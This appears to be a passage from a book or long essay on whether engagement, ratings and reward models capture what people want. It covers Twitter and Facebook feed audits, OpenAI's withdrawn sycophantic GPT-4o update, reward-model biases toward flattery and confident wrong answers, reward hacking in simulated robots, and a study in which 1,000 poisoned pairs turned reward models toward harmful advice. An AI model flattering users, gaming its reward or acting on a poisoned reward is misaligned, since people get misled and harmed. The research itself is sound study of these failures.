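The audit also depends on the users' honesty, since some may have hidden a preference for their own group. Agan and colleagues think this unlikely, because they didn't tell participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked had guessed. They also argue that dishonest answers should have distorted the results for the friend suggestions. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because for those suggestions they asked users how familiar each person was, not how much they wanted to add them, and people have little reason to lie about familiarity.

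Agan and colleagues could not see inside either algorithm, and the two differ in more than how much thought went into their data. Their audit gives good evidence that the feed's ranking departs from users' ratings in a consistent direction, but it can't prove that the ratings are closer to what people want. The researchers call deliberate choices "preferences" for convenience and accept that nobody can know for certain whether they are. Most of us will side with the ratings, because we think someone's considered rejection of a prejudice represents them better than their reflexive response does.

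### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting several kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked whether users wanted what this ranking gave them. For each of 806 American users, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated both sets of tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

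Each person judged tweets from both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the results. The comparison with the chronological feed also accounts for whom people chose to follow. If the ranked feed contained more angry tweets only because users followed angry people, the chronological feed would contain them too.

Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more overall than the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations, or SD), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18 SD). Those political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 SD). Across the whole feed, the algorithm's selection also contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD) and left users feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD).

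These results only partly support the view that engagement is a bad measure. For tweets in general, predicting engagement gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted. It did worse on political tweets, which can hold people's attention by annoying them. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, time spent and stated preference conflicted.

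The study has other limits. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and it captured each feed at a single moment. Participants also considered about 20 tweets one at a time, which is not how people normally read Twitter. The extra attention may have improved their judgements, but it may also have led them to judge tweets they would otherwise have scrolled past.

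A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the kind of engagement matters. The researchers asked 715 American X users in 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and independence. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts the users followed, then measured which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed. They also recorded what some participants did over the following 24 hours. The table gives the average correlation with users' own ranking of values, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

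| Values associated with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Liking a post | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposting it | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replying to it | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promotion by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Users' likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies did not. People often reply to a post because they object to it. According to code Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm that treats an angry reply as a sign of interest will show the user more posts that anger her, and she will reply to those too. Its predictions would be accurate and would seem to confirm that she likes such posts.

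Epstein and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but have not tested it causally, and their data on individual users' engagement came from only 149 people. In a replication, the correlation with the algorithm's selection was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans. A post that clashes with someone's values is also not necessarily one they dislike, since a person who cares about kindness may want to read about cruelty in order to oppose it. Still, some of what people did on X matched what they said they valued, which is evidence against a simple conflict between what people say and what they do. The company's choice of which actions to count may explain much of the gap.

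### When people approve of flattery

Clicks are a crude measure, so a developer might ask people to judge what they receive. Chatbot users, for example, can give each answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

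OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring those answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It acknowledges that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

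Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, although none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

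This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because several changes went into the update at once. OpenAI also called its diagnosis an early assessment. Still, the episode shows that a model can win users' immediate approval and behave in ways that its developer finds unacceptable after watching it in use for a weekend. OpenAI based that judgment partly on further feedback from users, so it may reflect people reacting differently to a pleasant answer and to a chatbot that is always pleasant, more than experts overruling the public.

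Experiments give clearer evidence about individual users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models cleared 51% of them on average. The team ran these tests in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

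Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The instructions, given in a 2025 preprint, required one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

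After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their chances of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. In another experiment, participants read advice about an imagined conflict. They trusted the advice less when they believed an AI system had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

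Participants often described the approving model as objective or fair, so they may not have realised that they were rewarding flattery. A model trained on their ratings would learn to approve of whatever users had done, and predicting the ratings more accurately would only make it do so more reliably. Reward models can acquire a similar bias from the comparisons that developers train them on.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from a liking for flattery and how much from a dislike of condemnation. Cheng and colleagues explain that people tended to read neutral answers as mild approval. In the live conversations, the critical version condemned people whatever they had done. Some of them may have been in the right, so a user who gave it a low rating would not necessarily be showing poor judgement.

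Cheng and colleagues also measured users' willingness to make amends, which is not the same as what users want. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want reassurance and have no wish to apologise. A flattering model then gives her what she wants and perhaps harms her friend. To show that the model failed her by her own standards, researchers would have to tell her how it had been instructed and ask her again, perhaps a month later, whether she was glad of the advice. The experiments show that immediate approval is a poor guide to the quality of advice about other people, but they give less direct evidence about whether it is a poor guide to what the user wants.

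### When choices are the better guide

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say. A survey answer commits a person to nothing, may not predict what they will do, and may be an attempt to please the researcher. Suppose a man says he wants more foreign news and fewer cooking videos, but he skips every foreign story, watches the cooking videos each evening, and goes to bed in a good mood. His answer describes the person he would like to be, or would like others to think he is, and a feed based on it would bore him. The same may be true of some of the people who told Milli and colleagues that they didn't want angry political tweets.

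Choices can also reveal wants that people deny. A woman may say she no longer cares what her former husband is doing, yet look at his page every week. Her visits are good evidence that she wants to know, but much weaker evidence that she wants an algorithm to put his photographs at the top of her feed.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations, where people have had plenty of practice. For example, an experienced cook who reaches for the salt without thinking may know her own taste better than she could explain it in a questionnaire.

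Users' deliberate answers can also favor their own political side. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets that each user had rated and built a new feed from the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's own selection, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

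On Facebook, users' ratings had favoured their own race or religion less than the feed did, but ratings of political tweets favoured the user's own side more than the feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be a considered preference as well as a reflex. The pool of tweets was small, and the algorithm had chosen about half of it, so people might have welcomed more civil posts from opponents if there had been any. But if users do prefer a one-sided feed, a designer who refuses to provide it is acting on a view of what is good for them or for public debate, not just giving people what they say they want.

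One way to choose between the measures is to see which better predicts what people do later. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers to rank content can make people more likely to keep using a service. If so, the answers contain information about users' longer-term choices that clicks don't. But people may also come back out of habit, as Allcott and colleagues found with social media. And in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering model was the one people expected to use again.

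## What reward models learn from human comparisons

Besides collecting thumbs-up ratings like those that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, developers of language models show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model scores the language model's answers during training, because paying people to read millions of practice answers would be too expensive. Its predictions of what people will choose therefore also define the language model's goal.

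To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, r. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same request, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a prediction:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function from the noisy rationality formula, with β set to 1. A lead of 1 point predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points predicts 88%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the log loss on the recorded choices. Developers then test it on pairs they held back, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the answer people chose also has the higher score.

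The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to a request changes nothing. A more serious ambiguity arises because the formula treats all annotators as one person. If 70% of choices favour answer A over answer B, the best-fitting lead for A is 0.847 points. This could mean that every annotator slightly prefers A, or that 70% of them strongly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't separate the two cases, and a language model trained to maximise the score would give everyone A in both. Records of who made each choice could separate them, but the standard formula doesn't use those records.

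### Why length and lists can earn reward

Suppose that in every training pair one answer is both thorough and long, the other is neither, and people choose the first 88% of the time. A reward model that gives 2 points for thoroughness fits these choices exactly. So does one that gives 2 points for length, or 1 point for each. Held-out pairs from the same source can't distinguish these reward models, because thoroughness and length go together there too. The difference appears when a language model is trained to increase its score. If it pads a thin answer to the length of a thorough one, the first reward model gives it no points, but the second gives it 2, the same as the thorough answer.

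Real data are less tidy, so they contain some evidence about which feature matters, but the shortcut still helps the network predict. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time. A network with no other information about these pairs would minimise its loss by scoring the structured answer ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 points higher.

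Early in training, reward models learn shortcuts such as favoring longer answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer websites. Near the start of training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer and 57% on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed roughly level while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The minority of pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer gradually trained the network to use features that predict preferences better than length does.

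To measure how far finished models depend on such features, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while changing the rest as little as possible. They studied length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

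However, a reward model can strongly favor a feature without being wrong. The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually chose it too, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. The researchers could tell a shared preference from an error only because they had asked people about the rewritten answers. When they fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

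### Biases in leading reward models

Developers have known for years about reward models' bias toward longer answers and have tried to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for remaining biases in five reward models, including the one that then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The tests mostly used questions with known answers, which provided an outside standard for judging the models. People presumably want the answer to a maths problem to be right, whatever else they want from it.

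For school maths problems, the researchers compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, about 170 to 180 words, and then with a version of the correct one padded to about 480 words. The oldest of the five models had the familiar bias towards long answers. It did no better than chance when both answers were of normal length, but it favoured correct answers once they were padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, erred the other way. Padding a correct answer made them more likely to rank a short wrong answer above it.

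All five models were also biased against expressions of uncertainty. Starting the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models usually scored a confident wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. Training a language model on such scores tends to reward it for sounding certain, whether or not it is right. In multiple-choice questions, accuracy also depended on the position of the correct option. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording answers without changing their meaning can reverse a ranking.

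Fein and colleagues found that a simple correction reduces some of these biases. Just before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the answer as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers took answers that differed only in whether they contained a hedge, averaged the points for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents hedging. When the model scores a new answer, the correction removes the part of the answer's representation that lies along this direction. The method worked for length and uncertainty, and it reduced the effect of position in three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one percentage point.

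This treatment did not work on flattery. The researchers kept only the questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, then had the user propose an answer. An ideal model would agree with every correct suggestion and no incorrect ones.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63% | 60% |
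| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (the benchmark leader) | 31% | 89% |

Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. This is probably because users are often right, so good answers often agree with them. Part of reward models' bias toward flattery may also accurately reflect human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the more flattering of two answers about as often as people did, though not always in the same pairs.

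The other persistent bias concerned style. Reward models scored text slightly higher or lower when it resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Style, like agreement, is hard to separate from content, and no single direction captured it.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Correcting a reward score can have side effects in a language model trained on it, even when the correction works. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty subtracted from the reward for every hundred tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, while its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. The same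 training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift.

Their explanation is that length and confidence had both raised the reward, so when length no longer did, training put more pressure on confidence. Some of the change may also be a direct effect of brevity, since a short answer has less room for qualifications. Either way, a developer who checked only answer length would have considered the penalty a success.

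Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias, and an overcorrection that makes the answers worse can all look identical on such a set. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because the language model starts producing answers that the set doesn't contain. The auditor can distinguish the outcomes by examining what the trained language model writes and tracking several features, not just the one that the correction targets.

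The team reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved. The corrections may still have worked. Removing a direction, a method three of the same researchers helped to develop, passed one relevant test. When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

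### What more data and larger models improve

These biases might arise because reward models are too small or were trained on too few comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested this with about 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and measured log loss on three kinds of test during training.

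The loss fell steadily for models of every size on tests of flawed answers, such as ones with planted errors or well-written replies to the wrong question. On tests with checkable answers, in subjects such as maths and programming, the largest model improved on every test and the smallest improved on none. On tests of subjective preference, where the labels recorded which answer a person or another AI model preferred, the loss soon levelled off or rose.

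Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels help explain how their reward models scored on human preferences. Some labels favour long or heavily formatted answers, while the models became more neutral about style as they grew. People also disagree about what makes an answer useful or how long it should be, so the labels contain some noise that a model can't predict. When the researchers adjusted the results for style, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion one on human preferences. This weakens the simpler explanation that more data teaches a reward model what is correct but not what people want.

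Style does not explain everything, because more training data still brought no improvement after the adjustment. Wang and colleagues leave this as an open question. In one test, which used labels from trained annotators who followed written guidelines, adjusting for style made almost no difference, and the loss didn't fall with more data either. The adjustment also assumes that style is separate from what makes an answer good, and someone who finds lists easier to read might reasonably object.

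The forum data did help as a first stage of training, before the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary comparisons. After adjusting for style, this first stage made the largest model 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate at predicting the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The best accuracy was 69%. The test can't show how much of the remaining 31% is the model's error and how much is disagreement among the visitors.

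### A thousand pairs can reverse a preference

Training a reward model on a large amount of good data does not make its preferences hard to overturn. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took two leading reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs and trained them further on just 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer labeled as preferred.

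Before this, the Llama-based model had never scored the harmful answer above the sound one in 799 test pairs. After the medical training, it did so in 86% of pairs from seven other domains, including law, careers and home safety. After the financial training, the figure was 97%. Yet its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points, and it still outscored the unmodified version of the other model. A developer who looked only at the overall score could easily miss the change.

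Any further training might have caused the reversal, so Puri and Prakash also trained a version of the model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical advice, with the politer answer marked as preferred. This version favoured harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, so most of the reversal came from the specific preferences the altered models were trained on. The reversal was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what someone would do as ruler of the world, where the two altered models favoured the harmful answer in 17% and 37% of pairs.

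The experiment was deliberate sabotage, and ordinary annotators don't mark dangerous advice as better. But the result suggests that the reward model already distinguished sound from harmful advice in general, and that the new training changed which kind it rewarded. A thousand medical examples could hardly have taught it what bad legal advice looks like. A small change was enough to turn an accurate distinction into the wrong aim, much as only two minus signs separated Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed traveller from the sensible one.

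### What happens when training pursues the score

The reward models discussed so far scored existing answers, but training rewards a language model for finding new answers that score higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of the effects of this training. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller reward models, called proxies. The researchers then optimised answers for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

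They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For both, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they called d. The gain in gold score followed two curves:

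- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data, and β is not the rationality parameter. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall, while the proxy's score keeps climbing. In best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

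In these experiments, larger proxies and proxies trained on more data reached higher gold scores and lost less afterwards. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimization, whether that loss came from size or from data. This supports the view that better prediction helps. But the gold model's choices were perfectly consistent and defined what counted as good, so all the damage came from copying them imperfectly. People get tired, contradict themselves and sometimes choose things they don't want, and those errors would add to the damage.

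Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also describes these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

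Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If the comparisons provide no information about other answers, even a perfect learner can only choose the best of those 2M. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. Going by the formula alone, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain. The formula also implies that a developer should let the model's distance from its starting point grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

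Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters closely matched the predicted curve. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to the quality of any other, whereas real reward models generalise between similar answers. These experiments also did not ask people for their preferences.

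### Why the true reward falls

Noise in the proxy can explain why the true reward falls short of the proxy's prediction. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score 4 points above average are then only 2 points better on average, because noise accounts for the other 2. Selecting for higher scores still raises the true reward, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that this kind of noise cannot account for the decline in true reward.

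Experiments with simulated robots suggest another cause. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave reward models favourable conditions: over 52,000 comparisons for each task, labels based on a known true reward, and access to all the relevant information. They then trained some robots on the learned rewards and others on the true ones.

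| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The further forward the spoon got, the better the result, so the reward model learned to reward forward movement instead of closeness to the mouth. Both increase until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the person's face and behind the head.

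The reward models scored these failed robots above the successful ones, so poor learning alone doesn't explain their failure. The robots had found situations that the comparisons didn't cover, where the reward model's shortcut no longer matched the true reward. This is the same kind of error as the traveller's shaped reward, which fitted perfectly until the road changed, except that here the robot causes the change by pursuing the reward. Some reward models with more than 99% accuracy failed in the same way.

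A learned reward can also work for one policy and fail for the next. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers usually judge a reward model by the policy that trained alongside it. When the team used finished reward models to train new policies from scratch, some of the new policies failed. The original policy's success therefore did not show that the reward model had captured the intended behaviour. The paper recommends this retraining as a standard test.

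### Accuracy is a poor guide to the trained model

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the most accurate reward model often doesn't produce the best language model. One problem is that benchmarks contain answers from other sources, while in training the reward model judges the answers of one particular language model. In the paper's experiments, a reward model that had learned only from existing comparisons ranked 76% of similar pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs that the language model in training had written. Reward models that were accurate on existing comparisons but less accurate on the language model's own answers tended to be less effective for training.

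Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores above the current average, and the increase is larger the further above average it scores. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives almost the same score to all the answers that the language model is likely to write, these increases are very small. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow in this way.

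In one experiment, researchers took the scores that served as the true reward and shrank the differences between them without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, but a language model trained with it improved more slowly than with less accurate reward models, some of which ranked only about two-thirds of its answers correctly. Across the six reward models in the experiment, improvement in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative correlation comes from a small set that included a reward model designed to be accurate but to produce slow improvement, so it doesn't mean that accuracy usually does harm.

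These results are mainly about the speed of learning. Accuracy still protects against the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. If training with an inaccurate reward model goes on long enough, the true reward levels off and may fall. In best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. How much accuracy matters therefore depends on how a developer uses the scores.

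Some errors in a reward model do little or no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score for an answer usually makes little difference if the score is below the language model's current average, because training moves the model away from that answer anyway. The error also matters little if the language model almost never writes the answer.

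Other errors in the reward model help training. Suppose a language model writes an excellent answer, worth 1, once in a thousand attempts and a mediocre answer, worth 0.8, once in ten. All its other answers are worth −1. With accurate scores, the initial push towards the mediocre answer is about 89 times as strong as the push towards the excellent one, because the model writes the mediocre answer more often. Training soon concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer scores above average, so training moves directly towards it.

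Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design an accuracy measure that ignores errors that are probably harmless. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the language model's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers still have no reliable way to predict which reward model will train their language model best.

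The same work includes an experiment in which a language model's answer had to meet two requirements, such as starting with a verb. When one requirement was much easier, giving half the reward for meeting either one could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while giving no reward unless it met both could lead it to learn both. But many users would rather have an answer that meets one of their requirements than neither. For those users, the reward function that trained the better model was therefore the less accurate description of what they want.

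## Whether an AI that already understands human values closes the gap

Developers build reward models from language models that have already learned to predict a vast amount of text, much of it about what people want. If asked about the woman who scrolls at bedtime, a current language model will point out that she may be enjoying a few free hours or giving in to a habit she dislikes, and suggest ways to find out which. It can usually recognise a mistake from a short description and judge whether someone would welcome an outcome. Nobody wrote these distinctions into it. If it picked them up while learning to predict text, then prediction does seem to lead to knowledge of what people want.

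### Barnett's argument and the replies

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which Matthew Barnett published in 2023, makes this case about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. He addressed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned that alignment would be very hard. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a man wants to save his mother from a burning building and wishes for her to be further from its centre. A wish-granting device throws her out of the building. The wish would have had to cover everything the man cared about, including his mother's health, and a full list would be very long.

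Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values, identifying them and caring about them. A system understands them if its world model contains the information, identifies them if people can ask it how good any outcome is and get an accurate answer, and cares about them if they guide what it does. Barnett's claim is about identification. He agrees that MIRI never expected understanding to be the obstacle, and he doesn't argue that GPT-4 cares. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task", yet GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, even when that differed slightly from what they said. Barnett expected later versions to judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person, so that developers could use those judgements as the function for a system to maximise. He considers this a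 fair standard because the man in Yudkowsky's essay could have supplied all the missing judgements himself.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a highly intelligent system would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He expects the hard part to be getting a system to prefer those outcomes. The complexity of human values makes this harder, because more has to end up in the system's preferences, and knowing what people value does not put it there. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be part of the machine if anyone could build one, though friction in the bearings was never the main problem. Bensinger conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected language abilities like GPT-4's so early, but he denied that this made alignment much easier, since they had never considered poor language understanding a main difficulty.

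Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned, and he accepted another reader's summary of the disagreement. According to that summary, if human values are complicated, a system is very unlikely to end up with them by chance, but the target has become easy to describe because an instruction to ask GPT-4 what is good takes only a line of code. A defender of MIRI's view pointed out that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up would also take only a line. Others replied that a stranger would lack context and be too slow to consult on every decision, whereas a language model could share the knowledge of the system it was guiding.

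Barnett is right that an answer people can ask for is more useful than information buried in a network, since developers can check it and build on it. But once developers use a language model's answers as the goal for a powerful system, the model is serving as a reward model. Its answers then have to be right for any outcome the system might bring about, including many that nobody has thought to ask about. There is little evidence on whether they would be, but a good deal on how models answer more ordinary questions.

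### How closely models match people's moral judgements

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people from 233 countries made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) put thousands of such dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models. He calculated how much each of nine features, such as age or crossing the road illegally, shifted the choices of people and of each model. The distance between a model's nine numbers and people's fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size, so halving it takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering came closer to people, and the advantage was greatest for small models.

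These results support Barnett, though the participants' average may not be the right target. Participants tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status, and a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce that preference, even though many of them would probably disown it if they saw the results.

An average also hides disagreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models align closely with the overall preferences in the Moral Machine but exaggerate them until they are almost deterministic. How closely the models align also depends on the language of the question. If 60% of people would swerve in some situation, a model that always swerves is wrong about the other 40%.

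*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite trend in the major companies' models, which moved further from a representative sample of American adults as they became larger and more capable. Most models gave more weight than the sample did to the moral concerns that liberals emphasise, and less to those that conservatives emphasise. The two studies used different questions and different people, so both trends may be real, though the American result rests on a single sample. Someone would still have to decide which of these groups a model ought to resemble, and predicting each group more accurately would not settle that.

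Many studies report the correlation between a model's ratings and people's, which can make the match look better than it is. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison led by Matthew Grizzard, in which 940 people rated 60 situations and two OpenAI models predicted the average ratings. The correlation was high, but the predictions differed clearly from people's ratings in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral actions too favourably and bad ones too harshly. Correlation ignores this kind of error. If people rate three actions at −1, 0 and 1, and a model rates them at −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is perfect, even though the model rates the bad action as far worse than people do.

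A model can also reach the same moral judgment as people while attributing different motives to the person it judges. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five models rated the doctor's character and motives on a six-point scale. The table shows how the average rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud.

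| Rating | People | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acts from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wants to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wants to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

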